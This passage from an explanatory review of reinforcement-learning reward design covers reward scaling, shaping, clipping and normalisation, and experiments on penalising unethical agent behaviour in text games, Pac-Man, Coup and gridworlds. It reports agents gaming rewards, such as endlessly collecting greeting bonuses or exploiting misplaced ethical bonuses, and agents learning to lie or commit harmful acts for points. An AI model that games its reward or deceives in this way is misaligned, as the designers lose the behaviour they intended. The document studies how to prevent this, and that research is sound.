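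Sowerby and colleagues then wrote a program that sets rewards between −1 and 1 to maximise the action gap, both at the actual discount factor and at a lower one. For the textbook grid, it produced a step reward of −0.0223, a goal reward of 0.6119 and a penalty of 1, compared with the textbook's −0.04, 1 and 1. Over 100,000 steps, agents preferred the intended action 88,364 times with the new rewards and 83,666 times with the old. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount rather than the lowest possible one.

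A second test used a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95. The agent starts at the left end and can move left or right, and the goal is at the right end.

| Reward function | Action gap | Subjective discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the goal | 0.0024 | undefined |
| −1 per step | 0.0485 | 0.9249 |
| 1 at the goal and −1 per step | 0.0509 | 0.9238 |

The gaps are smallest at the left end, 59 steps from the goal, where a wrong move wastes one step. With the goal reward, that step delays the reward and reduces its value by 5%, a loss of 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0024. With the step cost, the agent incurs one more penalty, a loss of 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485. With both, the loss is the sum of the two. (The goal reward has no subjective discount because the researchers required a gap of at least 0.01.) As these gaps suggest, agents learned at similar speeds with the step cost alone and with both, and more slowly with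 the goal reward alone.

However, the action gap cannot be the whole explanation. Multiplying the goal reward by 20 would raise its gap to 0.0485, but an agent whose value estimates start at 0 would still move at random until it first reached the goal. Gaps can be compared only between reward functions of similar size, so Sowerby and colleagues kept all rewards between −1 and 1. The step penalty also helps by directing the agent's exploration, regardless of the size of the gap.

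The researchers next placed subgoals at every third state along the chain. An obvious design gave all 19 subgoals the same reward of −0.7, which kept the intended policy optimal when other steps had a reward of −1. Agents learned more slowly with these subgoals than without any, probably because stepping back and forth over a subgoal gives an average reward of −0.85 per step, while walking past the subgoals gives −0.9. Until the agent has learned about the goal, it does better by staying near a subgoal. When the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal, the subjective discount fell from about 0.95 to 0.82 and agents learned much faster.

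Giving every state its own reward could speed up learning further, but only if the designer chose the rewards well. One such reward function, with a subjective discount of 0.21, performed well, while another, with an action gap near 0, performed much worse. These tests cover small worlds and mainly one algorithm. The designer must also know the intended policy in advance, so the results are more useful for understanding why some reward functions lead to faster learning than for choosing rewards when the solution is unknown.

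### Tests of size and sign

Step costs, which are negative rewards, speed up exploration, and this might suggest that penalties are generally better for learning than bonuses. Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, appear to support this. They trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target, with a reward of −1 on every step until it succeeded and 0 afterwards. During training they added bonuses or penalties at random steps, regardless of what the arm did, and then tested the arm on the original reward.

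Extra penalties of 1 improved the success rate, and more of them improved it further. The best result came from a penalty of 5 on half of the steps before success, and larger or more frequent penalties gave worse results than this. Random bonuses of 1 did harm, and when they fell on more than half of the steps, the arm almost stopped learning.

The training method probably explains much of this. It rewrites about 80% of the recorded steps as if the place the object reached had been the target, and gives those steps a reward of 0. The random rewards affect only the other 20%. An extra penalty therefore widens the gap in reward between a failure and a rewritten success, while a bonus of 1 raises the reward for a failure from −1 to 0, the same as for a rewritten success. That equal reward caused the harm, and it need not occur with bonuses in another training method. Vargas and colleagues trained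 every arm with the same random seed, so some of the differences between settings may be chance.

Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, ran a better-controlled test. Their agent defends a simulated company network, and its original rewards are all zero or negative. It receives −0.1 or −1, depending on the machine's importance, when the attacker takes over a machine, −1 when the agent restores a machine, and −10 when the attacker disrupts a critical server. The researchers changed these rewards in five ways and trained 15 agents with each version. They evaluated every agent on the original rewards, against an attacker that knows the network's layout and another that has to explore it. The scores below are averages over 100 steps, and scores closer to zero are better.

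| Training reward | Informed attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −15.99 | −17.00 |
| All penalties divided by 10 | −15.95 | −43.70 |
| All penalties multiplied by 10 | −16.13 | −17.24 |
| −1 and −10 multiplied by 10, −0.1 unchanged | −15.68 | −42.21 |
| 0.1 instead of 0 on neutral steps | −15.46 | −17.01 |
| 1 instead of 0 on neutral steps | −15.85 | −17.21 |

Adding positive rewards made little difference. The agents did not learn to exploit them by, for example, avoiding scans that might reveal an attacker. Episodes had a fixed length, so an agent couldn't prolong them to collect more bonuses. The larger bonus did change the agent's priorities a little, because the difference in reward between a neutral step and losing a minor machine grew from 0.1 to 1.1.

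Two of the changes to the penalties did serious harm, but only against the exploring attacker. Leaving the smallest penalty unchanged while multiplying the others changed the task itself. The penalty for losing a minor machine fell from a tenth to a hundredth of the penalty for restoring one, so the agent had less reason to intervene early. Dividing everything by 10 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the poor result must come from the learning process. Bates and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak. Their algorithm's small, fixed bonus for random behaviour may also have contributed, because it counts for ten times as much when the other rewards are divided by 10, but they did not test this explanation.

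### Matching a potential to the starting estimates

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but its effect on learning speed depends on the agent's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid, using each square's true value as its potential. The best actions therefore had a training reward of 0, and all others had negative rewards. The agent learned quickly with starting estimates of 0, but with estimates of 1 or −1 it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, every action initially turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. At −1, even a poor action can turn out better than estimated, so the agent repeats it.

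Their solution is to add the same number, b / (γ − 1), to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This raises the added reward on every ordinary step by b. The right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the task's usual reward per step. Steps to a better state then tend to raise the estimate and other steps to lower it, whatever the values of Q₀ and r.

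They tested this on a grid where the potential measured closeness to the goal. When the task rewarded only arrival, the agent learned the optimal policy within 250,000 steps with the right value of b and made no progress with other values. When each step carried a penalty of 1, the right value of b again worked best, but some training runs still failed completely. At γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, b is 1, which lowers every potential by 20. The potential has to be zero where an episode ends, so an agent that runs out of time receives an added reward of nearly 20 on its last step. Some agents learned to return to the place where an earlier episode had run out of time. The shaping still preserves the optimal policy, but an agent could take a very long time to find it.

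The method also helped when used with a neural network in the mountain car task, which has a step cost of 1. The potential was the car's speed, and b = 1 produced the most reliable learning. Müller and Kudenko cancel the step cost, which removes the effect that helped the courier robot find its customer. A step cost pushes the agent to try everything, which is useful when it knows nothing about where the goal is but wastes time if a good potential already points towards the goal.

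### Why large rewards disturb neural networks

In a table of estimates, multiplying all rewards by 1,000 multiplies every estimate by 1,000 and changes nothing else. A neural network is more sensitive to the scale of rewards because it changes its parameters after each example by an amount that depends on its error, and larger rewards bring larger errors. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) shows that this effect is stronger in the earlier layers than in the last. In the last layer, the size of a change is proportional to the error. In the earlier layers, the error is also multiplied by the last layer's weights, which grow with the values the network has to predict. Doubling those values therefore quadruples the changes to the earlier layers. A change that is too large can make the network's predictions much worse.

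A designer can reduce the step size, which shrinks every update, but when large values are rare this slows learning on the ordinary ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a small network to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. Nearly all were below 1,024, but every thousandth example was 65,535. To remain stable when the large number appeared, the network needed a step size one-tenth of that used with automatic rescaling, and it hardly improved on the smaller numbers. A crash penalty of 1,000 in a task with rewards around 1 creates the same situation. This is a practical reason for Massiani and colleagues' advice to use the smallest penalty that is large enough.

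### Clipping

The best-known remedy comes from DQN, a DeepMind system that used a single algorithm to learn many Atari video games. Some games give single points and others give thousands, so DQN clips the rewards, changing anything above 1 to 1 and anything below −1 to −1. The agent then learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games.

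Reward clipping doesn't suit every game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, but after clipping it is worth no more than eating a pellet. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained without clipping learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than one trained with clipping, which showed no preference for ghosts.

Clipping is especially risky for added rewards because their effect depends on their size relative to the task's reward. A greeting bonus of 0.3 was harmless for the courier robot because a delivery earned 10. Clipping leaves the bonus at 0.3 but reduces the delivery reward to 1. The robot then stops delivering, because the detour is worth 0.53 and greeting forever is worth 3. Clipping also breaks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. In the earlier example with states A and B, moving from A to B gave a reward of 2.5 and moving back gave −3.2.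 Clipping changes these to 1 and −1, so moving back and forth forever is worth 0.53 instead of −2. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the features of modern training systems that make it necessary to check whether such guarantees still hold.

### Adaptive normalisation and compressed values

Van Hasselt and colleagues' alternative, Pop-Art, rescales what the network has to predict and leaves the rewards alone. It keeps a running average μ of the target values and a running measure σ of their spread, and trains the network to predict (target − μ) / σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions, once converted back to the original units, stay exactly the same. Without this adjustment, a single large reward would alter the estimates for every state. Converting back to the original units also keeps a penalty the same size relative to the other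 rewards. Subtracting an average from the rewards themselves could change the optimal policy in any task that can end early.

Across 57 Atari games, the typical size of the network's parameter changes varied by more than six orders of magnitude without reward clipping, by almost four with clipping and by less than two with Pop-Art. The range without clipping was too wide for any single step size to suit all the games. The Pop-Art agent matched or beat the clipped agent's actual game score in 32 games. The median difference was only 0.4%, so Pop-Art's main benefit was letting the agent learn from the true rewards without losing performance overall.

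Normalisation matters more when one agent has to learn all the games together. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) reports median scores as a percentage of human performance:

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Original rewards |
|---|---|---|
| With Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |
| Without | about 60% | close to 0% |

A third approach compresses the value scale. One common formula replaces a value x with

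sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

which turns 1 into 0.415 and 10,000 into 109. The network predicts the compressed number, and the algorithm converts it back when it needs the real value. *Return-based Scaling* notes that such formulas shrink large errors but hardly affect small ones, which changes what the network concentrates on learning.

Compression can make an agent greatly underestimate rare penalties. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a penalty of 10,000 and otherwise earns 0. Its true expected value is −100. A network that learns the average of the compressed outcomes arrives at −1.09, which converts back to about −3.4. This does not happen when outcomes are certain, because there is nothing to average.

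### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use all of these remedies, often without comment. *Reward Inflation* (2026) replaces each Atari reward with its sign (−1, 0 or 1) in its DQN experiments but reports the unclipped scores. *D3DWA* (2026), on robot navigation, divides every reward by 100 so that the network can track the values. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) compresses its novelty rewards with logarithms because their raw size varies so much between tasks that a suitable weight is hard to find. These rewards serve as bonuses in some experiments and penalties in others.

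Rewards can also be too small. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) varied the reward size in Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, and measured performance from 0 for random play to 1 for perfect play. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, the standard algorithm A2C scored 0.002 on its own and 0.996 with Pop-Art. When Luo divided the rewards by 1,000, both versions scored close to 0.

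Luo mainly studied Disco103, a learning rule found by an automated search. It uses compressed values and keeps a memory of its earlier updates. Disco103 scored at least 0.8 with multipliers from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo erased the memory after every update, it reached that score only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000, so compression alone did not protect it against small rewards. Erasing the memory did not have this effect in another game, a version of Breakout. Automatic methods have made the overall scale of rewards less of a concern, but the designer still has to choose the size of a bonus or penalty relative to the task's reward.

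### The optimal reward argument

It might seem that an agent should do best on the original objective when it learns from the original reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto argued that this is generally false for agents with limited time, memory or foresight. They separate the objective by which a designer judges the agent from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is then

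r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

where h is everything that happens to an agent that learns from r, and F scores that history by the designer's objective. The history includes the agent's early mistakes, so a reward function that speeds up learning can win even if it describes the objective less exactly.

Suppose that, in the ten-room building extended to 20 rooms, the designer only wants the robot to reach the customer once within 1,000 steps. If the robot learns only from a reward of 1 for arriving, its chance of success is less than one in a thousand. If it learns from a penalty for each step instead, it always succeeds, because it needs at most 609 steps. Singh, Lewis and Barto found a similar effect in the Hungry-Thirsty world. The objective there counts only hunger, but the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the best reward function also depended on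 thirst.

An agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward, because it would already follow the best policy for the original one. The benefit of changing the reward therefore depends on how the agent is limited. Van Hasselt and colleagues found an example in the Atari game *Time Pilot*. The agent trained on the real scores went straight for the valuable mothership, which took it quickly to the next level. The agent trained on clipped scores ignored the mothership and shot at everything that moved, and it finished with more points. The researchers attribute this partly to short-sightedness, since at γ = 0.99 both agents considered only about the next dozen seconds of play. A more far-sighted agent might have done better with the real scores.

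## Experiments on undesirable and unethical behaviour

The effect of a penalty on performance depends on how much the bad behaviour was helping. If the behaviour is a mistake that lowers the score, a penalty can improve performance, as reward clipping did in *Time Pilot*. If the behaviour raises the score, stopping it should lower performance, as it did for the tea robot that gave up its shortcut over the rug. A lot of bad behaviour doesn't affect the task reward.

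### Mistakes that lower the score

Engineers can often recognise a mistake in a trained agent without being able to write a rule that covers every case of it. Carmel and Katz (2023) address this problem in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*. They record what a trained agent does and label each pair of state and action as desirable or undesirable. A program uses these labels to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that can also classify unlabelled pairs. Engineers can read the tree to check that it has picked up the right pattern. They then retrain the agent, reducing its reward whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable.

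Carmel and Katz tried this on three systems. Aurora, which decides how fast a computer sends data over a network, wrongly slowed down when conditions were nearly perfect. A traffic-light controller sometimes gave the green light to empty lanes while cars queued in others. The third agent played Snake, a game in which a growing snake has to eat apples without hitting a wall or its own tail. The agent sometimes turned away from the apple when nothing was in its way.

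The method changes the reward by multiplication. If a mistake earns a positive reward, the program multiplies it by a number α between 0 and 1. If the reward is negative, the program divides it by α. With α = 0.1, the rewards in Snake change as follows:

| Event | Original reward | Training reward if the move is a mistake | Equivalent added reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats an apple | 10 | 1 | −9 |
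| Moves closer to the apple | 1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Moves away from the apple | −1 | −10 | −9 |
| Dies | −100 | −1,000 | −900 |

Multiplying a reward of 0 by α would leave it at 0, as with the tea robot's step onto the rug. This problem does not arise in Snake, where every move has a nonzero reward, but it would in a version that rewarded only apples. The multiplier also ties the size of the penalty to the task's reward instead of the seriousness of the mistake. Suppose the apple is above and to the left of a snake that is moving up. The penalty for a needless turn to the left is 0.9, because the turn still brings the snake closer to the apple, while the penalty for a needless turn to the right is 9. Carmel and Katz call their choice of a multiplier quite arbitrary and note that an added penalty could replace it.

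| System | Labelled mistakes | Labelled good actions | Fall in the share of mistakes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 11,000 | 11,000 | about 60% | held or rose |
| Traffic lights | 14,000 | 82,000 | about 89% | rose |
| Snake | 3,500 | 18,000 | about 93% | fell by about 1.5% |

The reward in the last column should be the original reward, because Carmel and Katz measured it in test runs and the multiplier is part of the training program. They do not explicitly say that they switched the multiplier off for testing, but leaving it on could only have lowered the retrained agents' scores, so it cannot explain the gains.

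Those gains make sense, since slowing down on a clear network or holding up a queue of cars works against the task. But a decision tree that imitated the original traffic controller, without penalising mistakes, also outscored it. The tree did slightly better than the retrained agent, although it made more of the labelled mistakes. In Snake, it is unclear whether retraining lowered scores at all, because Carmel and Katz trained only four agents for each value of α, and in a second comparison the agents retrained with α = 0.1 scored slightly higher than the originals.

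The experiments only partly test the idea that engineers don't need to know the rule. For Aurora, the researchers identified mistakes using their own rule, which required very low latency and a ratio of sent to received data below 1.2 in all of the last ten readings. The finished tree relied on thresholds of 1.195 and 1.2, so it reproduced a rule the researchers already knew.

### Harm that the task reward ignores

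Harm to bystanders often has no effect on an agent's score, and a designer cannot list every kind of harm in advance. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2018) proposed inferring the missing rewards from records of ordinary human behaviour. It assumes that most people behave ethically whatever else they are doing. For example, a jogger and a shopper take different routes along a street, but both go round a child in the way. If the records cover people with many different goals, the actions that nearly all of them take or avoid should reflect shared norms.

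The method, called ethics shaping, compares two probabilities for each action a in state s. P_Q is the probability that the agent takes the action, given its current Q-values, and P_H is the probability that a person does. The added reward is

- −cₙ × D if P_Q is greater than P_H, and P_H is below a low threshold
- +cₚ × D if P_Q is less than P_H, and P_H is above a high threshold
- 0 otherwise

The designer chooses the weights cₙ and cₚ. D measures how far the agent's whole policy in that state differs from people's:

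D = Σ P_Q(a | s) × ln [P_Q(a | s) / P_H(a | s)]

where the sum runs over all the actions available. The first case covers things the agent does and people avoid, such as cutting in line. The second covers things people do and the agent neglects, such as helping someone who is injured.

Suppose a robot can either walk over a baby or go round, and people walk over the baby 5% of the time. If the robot does so 70% of the time, D is 1.50. If it does so 10% of the time, D is only 0.02. The penalty therefore shrinks as the agent's behaviour gets closer to people's, and if the harmful act still helps with the task, the penalty may become too small to stop it completely. The bonus also shrinks, and disappears once the agent takes the action as often as people do, so the agent is less likely to get stuck collecting it, as the courier did with its greetings.

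A weakness lies in how the method estimates P_H. It counts how often people chose each action in a state and subtracts the average count, which leaves a difference Δ for each action. With the confidence setting that Wu and Lin used, 0.95, their formula reduces to

P_H(a | s) ∝ (0.95 / 0.05)^Δ = 19^Δ

Each extra observation of an action multiplies its relative probability by 19. If 101 people turned left and 99 turned right, the formula makes turning left 361 times as likely as turning right, so turning right looks like something people almost never do. A chance difference in the records could therefore be mistaken for a moral rule.

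Wu and Lin's experiments avoided this difficulty because a program generated the "human" data by walking at random while obeying ethical rules. In the first task, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. It receives a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of whom are crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, while entering a quiet baby's square hurts it. There are 48,620 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot has many ways to behave well while losing little reward. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more than it did without, and it learned the route about as quickly. It even comforted more babies than the simulated people did, because it planned its route instead of wandering.

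In the second task, a car had to avoid other cars and injured cats. With ethics shaping, it hit far fewer cats, and neither the original reward nor the number of collisions with other cars changed significantly. The third task replaced the cats with elderly people stranded in traffic, whom the car could rescue only by driving to their exact position. Ethics shaping increased rescues but slightly lowered the original reward. The car received 0.5 for every step it drove straight, so changing lanes to reach someone reduced its reward. Rescuing people may have lowered the reward more than avoiding cats did because the car could avoid a cat in many ways but reach a person in only one.

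*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem in 25 commercial text adventures from the 1980s. The player types actions in English and earns points for solving puzzles. The researchers spent six months annotating the games' source code to give every action a moral label. The label shows whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where trespassing is 1, theft 2 and murder 3.

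The games' own rewards often don't match these labels. In one scene the player finds the boss murdered and can call the police, go home, clean up the evidence or steal the dead man's watch, all of which earn 0 points. Elsewhere, strangling a lizard earns 3 points, and searching a pile of leaves loses 10, the same as torturing a princess. The researchers followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2% of the rewarded actions were immoral.

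The experiments tested two ways to improve an agent's conduct. The first changed the reward by adding a penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action. The second, called an artificial conscience, leaves the reward alone and subtracts 10 from the Q-value of any action judged immoral, which almost rules it out. An agent has to take an action before a penalty can affect its estimates, whereas the conscience works from the first step. Both methods were tested using either a language model trained on moral scenarios or the true labels to identify immoral actions. The immorality score below adds up the severity of all harmful acts towards others in an episode.

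| Agent | Immorality | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Trained on the game's reward | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty, language model as judge | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Conscience, language model as judge | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Conscience, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The conscience that used a language model to judge actions reduced immorality by 39% and hardly affected progress. The paper's text also gives a figure of 64%, but its table supports the lower one. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two of them, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, accounted for about half of the total reduction. When the conscience used the true labels instead, it almost eliminated immoral acts, so its effect depended heavily on the quality of the judgements. The language model was given only the action, such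 as "I take watch", without the surrounding scene.

The conscience outperformed the penalty, but the comparison was uneven. The penalty was only 0.5, so an agent that killed the lizard would still receive a reward of 2.5, while the conscience subtracted 10. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report results for larger penalties. They also point out that penalties have an advantage, because a reward can reflect the consequences of an action as well as the action itself.

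Behaving well reduced the agents' points so little because most of the bad behaviour didn't earn points. An agent that chose actions at random had an immorality score of 2.75 and made almost no progress, so much of the trained agent's 3.13 probably came from aimless behaviour too. On average, every agent completed less than 4% of a game. The experts who finished the games had an immorality score of 14.12, and an agent that got that far would more often have to choose between earning points and behaving well.

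### Misconduct that raises the score

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a later collection of 134 text games in which higher scores tend to go with worse conduct. They counted violations such as deception, theft and killing. One agent trained only on the game's points, and another also had an artificial conscience that lowered the Q-values of harmful actions during training. The researchers' own method mixes the trained agent's action probabilities with those of a classifier that favours harmless actions, without changing the training.

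| Agent | Points | Violations (random play = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Conscience during training | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Equal mix with the classifier after training | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9 | 94.7 |

Training on points increased the agent's misconduct, with 62% more violations than random play. Adding the conscience removed about nine tenths of that increase and reduced the points by 7%, so most of the violations must have been easy to replace with harmless actions that earned nearly as much. Mixing in the classifier after training reduced the points far more, because the classifier ignores points and the agent had no opportunity to find other ways to earn them. The violation figures in the last two rows understate how much this method can reduce misconduct, since they average over agents that were each steered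 away from a particular type. Steering fully against killing, for instance, halved killing compared with random play.

In a small version of Pac-Man, an agent can give up a well-rewarded act without losing much. In Neufeld's *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), Pac-Man receives 500 for winning, −500 for losing, −1 per step and 200 for eating a ghost. A rule of benevolence forbids eating the ghost, and one agent received a penalty for breaking it.

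| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.851 | 68.5% | 441.71 |
| Penalty | 0.142 | 82.0% | 433.74 |

Eating 0.709 fewer ghosts per game lowered the average score by about 142 points, but winning another 13.5% of games added back about 135, because each loss turned into a win is worth 1,000. Chasing the ghost was probably dangerous, and the agent without the penalty may have overvalued doing so. A more skilled player might have managed both to eat ghosts and to win, and the penalty would then have lowered its score more.

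Neufeld also blocked forbidden moves in the agent that had trained without a penalty. It then ate no ghosts but won only 46.6% of its games, with an average score of 25.22. When Neufeld blocked the remaining forbidden moves of the agent that had trained with the penalty, it won 86.3% of its games, with an average score of 448.23. As in MACHIAVELLI, the agent's performance fell much less when it could adapt to the restriction during training.

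*Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) reports an exception in the bluffing game Coup. Each player has two hidden cards, and each card permits certain actions, such as stealing coins. A player may claim to have a card they don't hold. If another player challenges the claim, whoever is wrong loses a card. The last player with any cards wins.

The method keeps separate rewards for different kinds of behaviour. Winning earns 10 and a successful lie earns 1, with two further rewards for catching lies and for provoking mistaken challenges. For every action the agent learns a separate Q-value for each reward, and it chooses the action with the highest weighted sum. If only winning and lying count, that sum is

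Q = Q_win + w × Q_lie

The lying reward is a bonus when its weight w is positive and a penalty when w is negative. The agent trained with w = 0, so it chose its actions only to win, though it still learned to predict its lies. Keane and colleagues then changed w without further training. At w = −1, a lie that is certain to succeed incurs a penalty of 1, a tenth of the reward for winning. If we ignore discounting and later lies, the agent should tell such a lie only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

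The researchers varied w from −5 to 5 and played 5,000 games at each setting. With negative weights, lying fell almost to zero and the share of games won hardly changed. With positive weights, the agent lied more and won less often. At w = 1, up to 70% of its actions were lies. When the researchers instead chose opponents that were difficult for each particular version, all versions won less often, but the pattern was similar.

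Keane and colleagues suggest that lying is useful in only a few situations in Coup. If so, a penalty changes only those few decisions, while a bonus pushes the agent to lie in all the others, where it is likely to be caught. This would explain why the agent could stop lying without retraining. However, the opponents did not keep learning during these tests. Players who noticed that the agent never lied could stop challenging it and avoid losing cards, so honesty might lower the agent's performance more against them.

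### Computing a weight that guarantees ethical behaviour

In all these experiments the designers chose the penalties themselves or tried several. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate a sufficient size, in a procedure they call ethical embedding. The designer first specifies an ethical reward e, made up of penalties for violating norms and bonuses for praiseworthy acts. The agent then learns from

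r′ = r + w × e

and the task is to find the smallest weight w above which every optimal policy is ethical. A policy counts as ethical if it has both the highest possible return from the penalties and the highest possible return from the bonuses. Requiring both prevents the agent from making up for a violation with good deeds. Among the ethical policies, the agent should follow the one with the highest original return.

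Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, a large enough weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical. The argument resembles the one for threshold penalties. Suppose an unethical policy earns g more original reward than the best ethical policy but d less ethical reward. Any weight above g / d then gives the unethical policy a lower total reward. A finite task has only finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it makes all the unethical policies worse than the best ethical one.

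Their example is the Public Civility Game, in which two agents walk side by side towards their goals and garbage blocks the one on the left. That agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit its neighbour, or push it into a wastebasket. It receives 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step. The ethical reward is −10 for hitting the neighbour and 10 for putting the garbage in a basket. The discount factor is 0.7. Three policies can be optimal, depending on the weight:

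| Policy | Original return | Ethical return | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Avoids hitting the neighbour | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Always uses the wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

To find the weight, the algorithm compares the two policies with the highest ethical returns. Always using the wastebasket is better when

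0.59 + 2.4w > 1.43 + 1.2w

which means w > 0.7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 0.71, which makes both the penalty and the bonus 7.1. The agent then learned to use the wastebasket within 1,500 episodes.

The original return falls by 87%, from 4.67 to 0.59. Most of this drop comes from the discount factor, so it exaggerates how much good conduct harms performance. The returns correspond to reaching the goal in four steps and in six, so the civil agent arrives only two steps later. Without discounting, the two returns would be 17 and 15.

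To compare the policies, the algorithm has to find the best policy for every possible weight, so it must solve the task before the agent starts to learn. This is feasible on a small grid but not in a game like MACHIAVELLI. The guarantee fails if no policy is ethical by the definition above, for example if the only way to reach the wastebasket were to push the garbage into the neighbour.

### When averages hide the worst episodes

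Another limitation of a fixed weight on violations, even a well-chosen one, is that it can treat different patterns of violations as equal. Suppose one agent commits a single violation in every episode, while another commits none in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. With a fixed penalty and no discounting, both receive the same average penalty. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* that the difference matters because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another.

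The experiments train agents in Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers resources and fights or eats creatures. Each of three tests forbids one behaviour that raises the score: killing harmless animals, taking more than eight units of wood, or killing hostile creatures more than five squares away. The basic penalty is 10 per violation.

One group of agents learned from the game's reward plus a weighted penalty. Another learned from a score for the whole episode, which tolerates a set number of violations. If one is allowed, an episode with game reward R and v violations is worth

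R / (1 + exp(−12 × (1.5 − v))) − v

With R = 20, an episode scores about 19 after one violation and about −2 after two. The second violation therefore cancels everything the agent has earned, however much that is. So that the agent can learn this, Singh and colleagues reward each step with the change it makes to the episode's score, and include the running totals of reward and penalties in the agent's input.

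The methods looked the same when plotted by average score and average violations. Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average scores on the worst tenth of each agent's episodes. In these episodes, agents trained on whole-episode scores averaged 1.04 violations, those with an adjustable limit on average violations averaged 1.14, and those trained with weighted penalties averaged 2.20. Giving the running totals to agents with weighted penalties did not cap their violations in the same way, so the difference came from the training reward and not the extra information. The results come from three training runs per setting.

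### The choice of where to place rewards

Neufeld objects that work on ethical agents contains little discussion of how or why its rewards are placed where they are. Ethical embedding illustrates the problem, because it calculates the weight of the ethical reward but takes the reward itself as given. In Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' formula, the agent earns the bonus for any push while the garbage is in a wastebasket. Read literally, this would let the agent collect the bonus on every step by pushing at nothing. The reported ethical return of 2.4 equals a single bonus on the fifth step, so the simulation evidently gave the bonus only once. If it had given the bonus every time, the policy with the highest ethical return would have been to stand still and push forever, and a large enough weight would have guaranteed that behaviour.

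In Coup, the agent receives the lying reward only when a lie succeeds, so a negative weight penalises successful lies but not failed ones. At w = −1, the expected penalty is 0.9 for a lie with a 90% chance of success and 0.1 for one with a 10% chance. The game's rules already penalise failed lies, since a player caught lying loses a card. In a setting where failed lies had no consequences, the agent would have little reason to avoid lies that were likely to fail.

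Singh and colleagues faced a similar gap in Craftax, whose built-in achievement record registers the killing of each type of creature only once per episode. A penalty based on that record would apply only to the first cow killed in an episode, and an evaluation based on it would not count later kills. The researchers therefore detected each death directly.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that moves around a bridge where other people are walking and must not push anyone off. The agent receives a penalty only when it directly violates this obligation, because a broader reward function can easily encourage the wrong actions. For example, if the agent received a penalty for every step spent near another person, to encourage caution, it could reduce that penalty by pushing the person into the water.

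Published research offers little guidance on such choices. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work on ethical agents and found that most papers change either the reward or the policy, and that a majority do not explicitly state the ethical requirements they implement. Few research groups use the same test environments. Studies generally compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethical component, which shows that a method has an effect but not that its rewards are better placed than another method's. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, add that combining several moral considerations into one number can hide the trade-offs between them. Jiminy Cricket, for example, used the same penalty of 0.5 for trespassing and murder.

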